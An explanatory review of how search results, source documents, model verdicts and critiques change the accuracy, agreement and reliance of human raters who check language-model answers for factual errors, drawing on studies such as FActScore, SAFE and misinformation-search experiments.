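# Giving Raters Search Results, Source Documents or Model Critiques When They Judge Factual Accuracy

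## What raters do when they check facts, and how an aid's effect is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions in fluent prose, and some of what they write is false. Companies that build these models pay raters, whom many papers call annotators or labelers, to read the answers and mark which statements are accurate. Developers use these labels to train models to produce more of what raters approve, and to estimate how often a model gets its facts wrong. Because raters sometimes accept false statements and reject true ones, developers and researchers often give them an aid, meaning anything the rater sees beyond the question and the answer being judged, such as a source document, search results, a second model's verdict with its reasons, or a model-written critique of the answer.

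An aid can help raters judge some statements and mislead them about others. The usual summary figure, the share of correct labels, can hide both effects, so researchers also use several more specific measures.

### The rating task

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a typical version of the task. The researchers took prompts that people had typed into Google's chatbot in late 2023 and early 2024, along with the chatbot's responses, and split the responses into sentences. A rater saw the prompt, the full response and one target sentence. For the prompt "Why are some lakes green?", the target might be the sentence stating that certain nutrients fertilize algae. The rater could search the web and then chose a label: "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported" or "Disputed", with further options for sentences that contained nothing to check and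 for raters who could not judge with confidence. A sentence was accurate only if every factual claim in it was accurate. To score the raters, the researchers reduced the labels to two, counting "Unsupported" and "Disputed" as inaccurate. They counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

Raters can judge a whole answer, a sentence or a single claim. One label for a whole answer is quick to give but doesn't show which statements are false. Jain and colleagues chose sentences because reliable reference judgments were easier to collect for them than for whole responses. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) split 170 Japanese answers into 1,913 claims, about eleven per answer, and had annotators label each one as supported by the evidence, refuted by it, or neither. They fixed a reference time for every label because a claim about who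 runs a company, for example, can become false. They also recorded whether each claim answered the question directly. Only a quarter did, so a rater can be right about most of an answer and still miss the one error that matters to the person who asked.

Researchers call the label they treat as correct the gold label, and it usually comes from better-trained raters. In the Google DeepMind study, three people trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the majority label became the gold label. Niwa and colleagues also used three professional annotators, who all looked at the same pre-collected web pages, up to ten per claim, and noted the passage they relied on. If one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and another found none, the researchers kept the label based on evidence. The annotation cost about 7.50 US dollars per claim.

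Gold labels can be wrong too. When two more annotators relabeled 50 of the Japanese claims, all three sets of labels matched on 94%, but the new annotators were given the passages the first group had used. The figure therefore measures how consistently people interpret the same passage, not whether they would have found it themselves. The annotators could not reach a verdict on 29% of the claims, although nearly every claim had candidate pages to inspect.

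Labeling errors affect training and evaluation differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, the model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. If raters accept a false but plausible sentence, training rewards the model for writing similar ones. In evaluation, false sentences marked true and true sentences marked false can cancel out, so the overall error rate can be correct even when many labels are wrong.

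Ordinary raters work under much tighter conditions than the people who set the gold labels. The first Google DeepMind experiment recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform, without selecting them for skill at checking facts. They completed about 25 sentences an hour, and an individual rater matched the gold label 75.1% of the time. The task is hard partly because a rater who has never heard of the subject cannot notice that a date looks odd and has to find a source from scratch, and partly because language models state false things as confidently as true ones. Lack of effort seems to explain less. In a later experiment on a harder subset, unaided accuracy was 67.3% without a bonus and 68.9% with a bonus equal to the hourly rate, a difference well within chance. Practice appears to matter more, because unaided accuracy on the full set had reached 82.7% by the last round with the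 same pool of raters. Any study that compares aided raters in one month with unaided raters in another therefore risks attributing the effect of practice to the aid.

### The kinds of aid

Some aids leave more of the judgment to the rater than others. The table orders them roughly by how much they leave, using one false claim from the Japanese data, that there is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan. The contents of the aids are invented for illustration.

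| Aid | What the rater might see | Work left for the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Source document | A government page on emergency services, in full | Find the relevant passage, read it, judge |
| Search results | Ten links with short snippets | Pick a trustworthy source, read, judge |
| Selected quotes | One sentence stating that users pay nothing | Decide whether the quote settles the claim |
| Explanation | A paragraph arguing that the claim contradicts the government page | Check the argument and its sources |
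| Verdict | "Inaccurate" | Accept or reject |
| Confidence score | "Inaccurate, 95%" | Accept or reject, with a hint about how hard to look |
| Critique | "The answer wrongly tells the user to expect a bill" | Check each alleged flaw, and look for flaws the critique omits |

The first three are evidence-only aids, which give the rater material but no conclusion from a model. Someone or something still chose that material, and a word-for-word quote from a real page can leave out the next sentence, which qualifies it. The middle rows overlap in practice because an explanation usually contains a verdict. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared retrieved Wikipedia passages with ChatGPT's explanations, which contained verdicts.

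Critiques come last on the list and don't fit it neatly. A critique may give no overall verdict, but its purpose is to argue against the answer, and it can report a flaw that does not exist. A rater may also assume a sentence is correct because the critique doesn't mention it.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold between them

When the rater's job is to catch errors, the hit rate, H, is the share of inaccurate items that the rater marks as inaccurate. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of accurate items that the rater marks as inaccurate. Precision is the share of the rater's "inaccurate" marks that are correct. Accuracy is the share of all items that the rater labels correctly.

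Papers define "hit" and "false alarm" differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice from an AI system, and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice. A high false-alarm rate therefore indicates gullibility in that paper, whereas in fact-checking it indicates suspicion.

In an invented example, a set of answers contains 1,000 sentences, of which 200 are wrong. Unaided raters catch 60% of the errors and wrongly flag 10% of the accurate sentences. With an aid, they catch 80% and wrongly flag 20%.

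| | Unaided | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 120 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Accurate sentences flagged | 80 of 800 | 160 of 800 |
| Precision | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 80% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.53 | 1.68 |
| Criterion, c | 0.51 | 0 |

The aid helped raters catch 40 more errors and cost them 80 more false alarms, so accuracy fell by four points. The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which models a judge as someone who weighs the evidence that something is wrong and reports a problem once the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

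d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.8) is about 0.84, because 80% of a normal distribution lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above its mean. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the rater tells wrong sentences from accurate ones. It is the distance between the average evidence each kind produces, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the rater's threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the rater needs a lot of evidence before marking a sentence inaccurate, and a negative c means that the rater marks readily.

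In the example, d' went up, meaning the raters became better at telling wrong sentences from accurate ones. Separately, they became more willing to flag sentences. Had they kept their old false-alarm rate of 10% at the new sensitivity, they would have caught about 66% of the errors, and accuracy would have been 85%, slightly above where it started. Before discarding such an aid, researchers should change the instructions or the display so that raters flag less readily.

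The fall in accuracy also depends on how many of the sentences are wrong. The aid raises accuracy on wrong sentences by 20 points and lowers it on accurate ones by 10, so it raises overall accuracy whenever more than a third of the sentences are wrong. On a set that is half wrong, the same raters would go from 75% to 80%. Experimenters often build such balanced sets; Si and colleagues gave each participant ten true and ten false claims. Real answers usually contain a smaller share of false claims. Among the claims that Niwa and colleagues could settle, 21% were false, and those came from 2023 and 2024 models answering questions about misleading rumors. The share may well be lower for newer models on everyday questions, and false alarms would then reduce overall accuracy more.

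The distinction between sensitivity and criterion applies to model judges as well as people. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models and two people judged claims made by AI search systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, apparently because it applied a stricter standard to borderline wording. Measured against the same annotator, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient, missing 14 unsupported claims and raising 6 false alarms. Raters who followed one of these models' verdicts as an aid would adopt its threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes that when models oversee other models, longer records of how an answer came about could make the overseer more likely to reject it, raising false alarms on correct work without reducing sensitivity.

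When an aid flags claims as unsupported, its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is worth measuring separately. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators used web search results to check the output of VeriScore, an automatic method, without seeing its labels. On claims where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A rater who accepted every "unsupported" flag on those claims would be wrong on about one in three.

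The function z is infinite at 0 and 1, so a rater who catches all ten errors in a short session has no finite d' until the analyst applies a correction. When each rater judges only a few items, the choice of correction can change the result.

### Agreement

Gold labels are expensive, so many projects report how often raters agree with one another. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters when one label is common: two people who each mark 80% of sentences accurate, at random, will agree on 68% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance,

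κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the invented example, two unaided raters who make their mistakes independently would agree on 76% of the sentences. Each marks a fifth of them inaccurate, so chance agreement (p_e) is 68% and kappa is only 0.25.

Agreement between raters depends heavily on what they have in front of them. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two annotators compared 400 short answers with a reference answer and reached a kappa of 0.95. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students judged 200 claims from model-written biographies and gave the same label on 73% of them. Raw agreement is never lower than kappa, so their kappa was at most 0.73. Raters with a reference answer only have to compare it with the answer they are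 judging, while raters without one have to research the claim and can reach different conclusions because they use different sources.

An aid can make raters agree more without making their labels more accurate. Suppose both raters in the example copy the labels of one model that has the same hit and false-alarm rates as they do. Their agreement rises from 76% to 100% and their kappa from 0.25 to 1, but their accuracy stays at 84%. Something similar happened in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), where groups of five people labeled quotations. All five agreed 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time when the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's suggestions. The task was subjective and had no right answers, so the rise in agreement doesn't show that the labels improved.

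Copying also undoes the benefit of hiring several raters. In the first Google DeepMind experiment, taking the majority label of several raters raised unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. Majority voting works because people make different mistakes, so it can't correct a wrong verdict that they have all copied.

### Reliance

To see whether raters use an aid well, researchers split the items by whether the aid was right. If the aid is right on a share p of the items, overall accuracy is

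A = p·A_right + (1 − p)·A_wrong

where A_right and A_wrong are the raters' accuracy on the two groups. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the aid is right 80% of the time. Unaided raters score 80% on the items where it is right and 60% on the others, which makes 76% overall. With the aid they score 90% and 35%, or 79% overall. The average improves by three points while accuracy collapses on exactly the items where human judgment was most needed. If the same raters behave the same way with an aid that is right only 60% of the time, overall accuracy falls from 72% to 68%.

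Jain and colleagues use this split to define the two failures. Under-reliance is judging wrongly when the aid was right, and over-reliance is doing worse than unaided raters on items where the aid was wrong. The comparison with unaided raters matters because sentences that a model gets wrong also tend to be harder for people, so a low A_wrong might only reflect hard sentences. The split works less well for evidence-only aids, because "the aid was wrong" then refers to a verdict that the rater never saw, and the quotes behind a wrong verdict may be sound.

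Deference means adopting the aid's view in place of one's own judgment, whether or not the aid is right, and it differs from both failures. A rater who defers to a model that is right 99% of the time will show almost no over-reliance in the data.

The split also does not show what any one rater would have said alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that a correct final label may mean that the aid changed the rater's mind or merely that the two happened to coincide. Their solution is to ask for a judgment first, show the aid, and then ask again. They keep only the cases where the first judgment and the aid disagreed, and compute two ratios:

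- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the aid was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was right at first and the aid was wrong, the share in which the person held on.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user of the aid scores 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues tried them on about 200 people spotting fake hotel reviews with advice from a simple text classifier. With advice alone, RAIR was 30% and RSR 72%, so participants mostly kept their own opinion, whether it was right or wrong. When the interface also highlighted the words behind the advice, RAIR rose to 39%, while RSR, at 69%, did not change significantly. Overall accuracy reflected little of this, at 54% with advice alone and 56% with highlighting.

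*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists two simpler ratios. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's answer, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. Neither accounts for whether the system was right, so they measure how much people defer to it but not how well. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counted 13 studies that report over-reliance, 8 that report under-reliance, 10 that use RAIR and 9 that use RSR.

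Definitions of over-reliance can conflict on the same case. If a rater is wrong, receives a wrong verdict and stays wrong, the traditional scheme in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because the aid changed nothing. Comparing over-reliance rates across papers therefore requires checking what each paper counted.

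Asking for a first judgment also helps prevent the aid from anchoring the rater's answer. For this reason, *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels texts by attributes of the speaker, shows model output only after the annotator has decided. But the extra step takes time, and people who have already committed to an answer may defer less than they would if they saw the verdict from the start. RAIR and RSR measure reliance when raters answer first, so deference could be higher in a workplace that displays the aid immediately. Where a first judgment is impractical, researchers compare separate groups with and without the aid, which gives A_right and A_wrong but doesn't show whether individuals changed their minds.

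### Three baselines

Every result for aided raters needs something to stand against, and three comparisons matter.

Most studies test whether an aid improved raters' work by comparing aided raters with unaided raters drawn from the same pool at the same time and judging the same items.

Comparing the raters with the model labeling every item alone shows whether the raters add anything. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) asks why an AI system that judges better than people should not simply operate by itself. On the Google DeepMind sentences, the model alone scored 87.7%. An aid that raised the average first-round rater's score by ten points, a large effect for this research, would still have left that rater scoring below the model.

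The score for always following the model is what a rater would get by copying the aid on every item in the experiment. It often equals the model's own accuracy, but the two can differ when experimenters choose the items. The hotel-review classifier was right 86% of the time in general, but Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews so that its advice was right exactly half the time, and a participant who always copied it would have scored 50%. A critique may give no overall label, so the experimenter has to decide what counts as following it, for instance marking every answer that the critique faults as inaccurate.

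The hypothetical raters whose accuracy rose from 76% to 79% did better with the aid than without it, but they would have done better still by always copying the aid, which is right 80% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when a person with the aid outperforms both the person alone and the model alone, also called complementary performance, which the participants in their own study did not achieve.

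## Source documents and search results

The simplest aids supply evidence and leave the conclusion to the rater. Developers can hand every rater the same document, show them search results that someone else collected, or give them a search engine. In the Google DeepMind experiments, even the unaided raters could search the web, so an aid could help only if it improved on what they found themselves.

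The material raters receive affects what they judge as well as how much help they have. A rater with one document decides whether that document supports a statement. If the document is wrong or incomplete, the label can be factually wrong even though the rater did the job correctly. A rater with a search engine decides whether the statement is true, and a bad query or an unreliable page can produce a wrong label. Giving all raters the same search results saves them from searching and makes their labels more alike, but any gaps in those results affect all of them.

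### "Supported by this source" and "true"

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives guidelines for judging whether a source supports a statement, a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s passes if a typical reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source passage. Raters first use the context to work out the statement's full meaning. If a chatbot says "he was 25 years old" in a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, the statement to test is that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. A passage with his date of birth and the album's release date supports it, because raters can calculate his age. An output that omits important context or changes a small detail fails. The guidelines deliberately don't ask raters to judge whether the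 statement is true, which Rashkin and colleagues note would also require checking the quality of the source.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, measured support in long answers. They split each answer into atomic facts, short statements that carry one piece of information each, and counted the facts that a chosen knowledge source supports. For an answer y with a list of facts A_y and a knowledge source C, the score is

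f(y) = (number of facts in A_y that C supports) / (number of facts in A_y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether C supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that C does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies, with English Wikipedia as the source, because this pair satisfies the assumptions reasonably well. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates all three assumptions.

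A source can support a false claim or omit a true one. Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, and many people credit him with inventing the metal detector, but he only commercialized it. ChatGPT correctly stated that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, but Wikipedia did not mention the book. To see how often unsupported facts had support elsewhere, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 facts about little-known people that raters had labeled unsupported, and found support for three. With so small a sample, the real share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

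Wikipedia supported about 80% of the facts that the early 2023 version of ChatGPT gave about the best-known people, but 16% of those it gave about the most obscure. If a tenth of the unsupported facts about obscure people were true, the share that was accurate would be about 24%, so gaps in Wikipedia probably explain only a small part of the difference.

Text written by people often fails the support test too. Rashkin and colleagues' raters judged only 54% of the interpretable reference summaries in a standard collection of news articles to be supported. One summary said that the football club Blackpool were bottom of their league, which the article never mentioned, perhaps because the journalist assumed that sports readers knew. A developer who wants a summarizer to stick to its text should count that as an error, but one who wants to know how often a chatbot misinforms people should not.

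### Agreement when every rater reads the same source

Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time raters in Hyderabad, who had no background in linguistics. During a pilot, the raters wrote a justification for every label, and the researchers used these to revise the instructions. Five raters then judged each output in two steps. They first said whether they could understand the output without seeing the source, because people who can see the source tend to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out. After that, they saw the source and decided whether it fully supported the output.

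Pairs of raters gave the same label on the support question 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. Raters agreed less often with the experts, two of the researchers who labeled 50 outputs for each of two tasks and settled their differences by discussion. For answers to conversational questions, raters matched the experts' label 78% of the time and one another 89% of the time. The figures for news summaries were 86% and 89%.

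Most of the disagreements with experts involved vague wording, and the raters were more lenient. In one case the question was about a charity of John Mayer's, and the document's sentence about its founding gave only the surname. The raters accepted the answer, perhaps because they knew who was meant, while the experts marked it as unsupported. A majority vote can't correct a generous assumption that all five raters share. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) uses the same two steps with three raters per item and takes the majority label, so it has the same weakness.

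For FActScore, Min and colleagues hired freelancers through Upwork to check biographies that three systems had written about 183 people. A second freelancer relabeled a tenth of the data and agreed with the first on 96% of facts from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine. The graduate students described earlier, who judged similar claims without a reference answer, agreed on 73%, though differences in the claims and the raters may account for some of the gap.

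Min and colleagues classed 70% of the remaining disagreements as open to debate and 21% as annotators' mistakes. For example, raters could reasonably disagree about whether the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer, because he had produced a single music video. Such cases violate the assumption that support is beyond dispute. The overall agreement rate suggests that they are uncommon in biographies, but they would probably be more common in answers about history or politics.

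### Asking raters to search

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, tested whether evidence improves ordinary people's judgments of news. They randomly assigned American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, to three groups. One group opened an article and rated how misleading it was, from 1 to 7. A second searched for evidence and pasted in the best link they found before rating the article. A third first reviewed up to four links that the second group had found, including those most popular among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each of the 368 articles received 54 ratings from each group, 18 from each political group.

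Four journalists rated the same articles after doing their own research. Resnick and colleagues then asked how many workers' ratings they had to average to predict one journalist's ratings as well as the average of one, two or three other journalists' ratings did.

| | No research | Own search | Reviewing others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among raters (intraclass correlation) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
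| Correlation between liberal and conservative averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Correlation of one rater with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Raters needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

Both kinds of evidence helped. Reviewing other people's links produced the most agreement, while searching produced the best averages for groups of about five or more raters. Resnick and colleagues suggest that people who read the same links share their mistakes, while those who search separately make noisier judgments whose errors partly cancel. A project with only one rater per item loses nothing by supplying the links, but one with many may do better to let each rater search.

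The advantage of searching may be somewhat smaller than it appears. The search condition had harder instructions, and only 28% of the people assigned to it qualified, compared with 41% in the condition without research, so the searchers may have been more diligent to begin with. Workers who searched also followed the same procedure as the journalists, which could have brought their ratings closer together whether or not it made the workers more accurate.

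The effect on political disagreement also varied between sets of articles. On political articles from a set that Facebook had flagged for possible fact-checking, the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings rose from 0.69 to about 0.8 with either kind of evidence. On popular articles from another research project, it rose only from 0.83 to at most 0.85.

### When searching makes false articles more believable

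Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments with American participants and found that searching online can make people more likely to believe misinformation. Participants rated popular recent articles as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. The gold label for each article was the most common answer from professional fact-checkers, usually five or six per article. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of articles that participants rated true when the researchers told them to search online.

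| Study | Design | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | As in study 2, same articles months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Same people before and after searching, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
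| 5 | Separate groups, Google search compulsory | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the first four studies, searching made people about a fifth more likely to believe a false article. In the second study, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched to "false". This study had no group that judged twice without searching, so some of the switching may come from being asked again. The first and fifth studies do not have this problem because they compared separate groups.

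In the fifth study, participants also installed a browser extension that saved their queries and Google's top ten results. The researchers rated the news sites with scores from NewsGuard, which assesses the reliability of publishers. Of those searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable sites.

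Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics on which a search engine has little trustworthy material to return. Publishers of false stories copy from one another and use distinctive phrases, so searching for those phrases brings up the copies. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the participants' queries that included the full phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the queries with "famine" but not "engineered" did. Queries that contained the article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other queries. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search this way.

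Headline searches can't be the full explanation, however. They made up only about 9% of queries and, on these figures, roughly a quarter of the queries that returned an unreliable site. The comparison between people who saw good and bad results is also not randomized. Someone inclined to believe a story may phrase the query in a way that finds agreement, and would have believed the story anyway.

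The gold labels are also a source of doubt, because the fact-checkers agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of 0.42). When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. All five studies ran between late 2019 and late 2021, so the size of the effect may differ with today's search engines.

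### How far the two findings conflict

Resnick and colleagues found that evidence brought people's judgments closer to those of journalists, while Aslett and colleagues found that it led people to believe more falsehoods. Timing and article selection don't explain the difference well. Resnick's raters judged articles weeks or months after publication, when corrections have had time to appear, but in the third Aslett study, searching still increased belief in false articles three to six months after publication. The articles were also fairly similar, since nearly half of Resnick's came from an earlier project by several of the Aslett researchers, who picked popular articles from the same five kinds of outlet.

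How the two teams measured success explains more. Correlation with journalists measures whether raters rank articles in the right order. If searching made every article look somewhat more credible, the correlation would stay the same, but people would believe a larger share of the false articles. The Aslett data partly fit this pattern, since searching also raised belief in true articles. In signal detection terms, people who searched needed more evidence before they called an article false.

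A rough calculation shows how much of the effect this could be. In the first study, about 30% of participants who did not search believed the false articles. I assume that 60% believed the true ones, which is not far from the 65% to 80% that Aslett and colleagues report for true articles from mainstream outlets. If every answer other than "true" counts as a flag, sensitivity (d') barely changes with searching, from 0.78 to 0.81, while the criterion moves from −0.14 to 0.04, so people flagged less readily. Under the same assumption, sensitivity falls in studies 2 to 4, where the same people judged before and after searching. In study 2, for example, d' drops from about 0.71 to 0.58.

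So the measure alone does not resolve the conflict. In both of Resnick's research conditions, many more articles drew a consensus at one end of the scale or the other, and raters found those at the "extremely misleading" end less credible than before, so the shift was not only toward trust. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* gives a smaller example of falling credibility. When 104 viewers of misleading videos searched online afterwards, their average credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Those viewers had started out skeptical, and someone looking for reasons to doubt a claim may type different queries from someone who finds it plausible.

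The remaining difference probably lies in the people and the task. Resnick's workers had to pass a quiz on the instructions and answer at least two of four political knowledge questions correctly, and those in the search condition had to submit their query and the best link. Aslett's first four studies only encouraged survey respondents to search. Paid raters of model answers are more like Resnick's workers, but a company that tells untrained raters to "check online" and never inspects their sources is closer to the Aslett experiments.

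Neither team studied text written by a language model, and the mechanism may apply to such text only in part. A data void exists because someone has published a falsehood and others have repeated it. A date invented by a chatbot usually hasn't been published elsewhere, so a rater who searches for it is more likely to find nothing than to find false confirmation. But if the chatbot is repeating a rumor, the search can lead the rater straight to the pages where the rumor began.

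### When the evidence is missing

When a rater finds no evidence for a statement, the statement may be false, it may be true but obscure, or the search may have been poor. If raters work from a fixed source, the instructions determine how to label the statement. Rashkin and colleagues' raters mark a statement as not attributable if the source doesn't address it. They flag the item and leave it unrated if the source is garbled, too short to interpret or too technical to follow.

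The FActScore raters also marked facts as unsupported when the Wikipedia page did not mention them. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI and found that a Wikipedia sentence directly contradicted 13. Raters rejected another seven because the page as a whole left out something it should have mentioned, such as a film in an actor's list of credits. This inference is reasonable when the page is thorough but weak when it is short. Three more were annotation errors, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own page. One of these facts, that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, appeared on the newspaper's page.

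People with a search engine seem reluctant to admit that they found nothing. Resnick's workers could say that they did not have enough information, but they did so in fewer than 3% of ratings in every condition. By contrast, one of the four journalists used the option for 54 articles, about 15% of the set. In Aslett's second study, people who had been undecided about a false article were more likely to switch to "true" than to "false" after searching. If ordinary raters almost never say that they lack information, their labels include guesses that look like informed judgments, and a search that returns plausible but irrelevant pages may be enough to push those guesses toward "accurate".

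Source documents cited in a model's answer pose a similar difficulty, because they are usually on topic whether or not they support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), fourteen models wrote research reports with web citations, and another model judged each citation against the cited page. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 94% of cited pages were relevant to the claim, but only 48% supported its details. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, the figures were 96% and 77%. The judging model gave the same failing mark to claims that the page contradicted, omitted or left uncertain, so these figures don't show how many claims were false. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgments. Even so, a rater who checks only that the cited page is on topic would approve many claims that the page does not support.

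When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search more by raising its limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17%, while relevance stayed above 92%.

Where possible, a rating form should record "contradicted" and "nothing found" as separate labels, along with where the rater looked. Researchers can easily combine the labels later, as those at Google DeepMind did with "Inaccurate" and "Unsupported", but they can't separate judgments that were recorded under one label.

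### SAFE against human labels

A dispute about whether models check facts better than people also centers on the difference between support and truth. Wei and colleagues (2024) built SAFE, an automated checker that splits an answer into facts, runs Google searches on each one and decides whether the results support it. They compared its verdicts with the human labels from the FActScore project. Where the two differed, they examined a sample and judged SAFE right in most cases.

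However, the freelancers checked facts against English Wikipedia, as instructed, while SAFE searched the web. When a true fact was missing from Wikipedia but SAFE found it elsewhere, the freelancer's "not supported" and SAFE's "supported" were both correct answers to different questions. A referee who asks whether the fact is true will always side with SAFE. Min and colleagues found support elsewhere on the web for 3 of 30 unsupported facts, which suggests how often this could happen, at least for little-known people.

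Some of SAFE's wins could be due to real human mistakes, such as the overlooked newspaper page, and others to the raters' narrower source. The comparison doesn't separate the two, so it supports only the conclusion that a model with web search can correct many labels that people made from Wikipedia alone. To show that models judge evidence better than people, researchers would have to give both the same pages and the same question, or let both search the web.

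Web search also causes errors that a fixed source would avoid. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) introduces a rival checker, BAFE, which agrees with human annotations more often than SAFE does, and gives two examples of why. SAFE reads only the snippets on Google's results page. In one case the snippets lacked the relevant information, and SAFE labeled a correct fact unsupported. In another, repetitive snippets from its five queries led it to accept that the film "City of God" had 50 Academy Award nominations. BAFE sent one query and processed the top five results more carefully. Because the examples come from the paper that introduces BAFE and were chosen to show SAFE failing, they illustrate how these errors arise but not how often.

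### Time and cost

Raters read a supplied source quickly once they know the task. Rashkin and colleagues' raters took 375 seconds per conversational answer in the pilot, when they had to write out their reasons. They took 137 seconds when regular work began and 73 seconds by the end. News summaries, which required reading a whole article, took 264 seconds at the end, and descriptions of tables took 194. The Google DeepMind raters, who could search, spent about 144 seconds on each sentence, though on a different task.

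Annotating a biography in the FActScore project cost $4. Biographies contained between 26 and 41 facts on average, so each fact cost 10 to 15 cents. Niwa and colleagues' annotation cost $7.50 per claim, which is at least 16 times as much per judgment even when divided among their three annotators. Some of FActScore's saving comes from its format, because a freelancer who has opened one Wikipedia page can check many facts about the same person.

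Resnick and colleagues paid each rater 50 cents per article without research and a dollar with it. They estimate that matching one journalist costs $5.50 with eleven raters who do no research, or $4 with four who do. But their figure of 7.7 raters without research rounds up to eight, who would also cost $4. Paying extra for searching is more worthwhile when a project needs better labels. Sixteen raters who search match the average of three journalists for $16 an article, while 54 raters without research cost $27 and do not match the average of two.

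## Model verdicts and explanations compared with evidence alone

Raters who read sources spend minutes on each claim. A developer can instead have a model read the sources and show the rater only its verdict and a short explanation. That saves time, but a rater who no longer reads the sources may miss the model's mistakes. Three controlled experiments, all with models released before 2025, measured both effects.

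### Passages or an explanation

Si and colleagues recruited 80 people on Prolific and divided them into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims from FoolMeTwice, a collection of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia pages to fool others who had to verify them. The researchers used only claims that take at least two Wikipedia sentences to verify. They also discouraged participants from searching the internet, so the group that saw only the claims had to rely on memory. That group scored 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The unaided raters in the Google DeepMind experiments could search and did much better, though on different material.

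A second group saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim, nearly 1,900 words in total, picked by a search program. The interface showed the top paragraph in full, opened the others when clicked and highlighted words from the claim. For 81.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs contained all the evidence needed to settle them.

A third group saw an explanation instead. Si and colleagues gave the same ten paragraphs to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in the summer of 2023, and asked it to explain in a short paragraph whether the claim was true. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time. Without the ten paragraphs, it was right 59.5% of the time, about as often as people working from memory.

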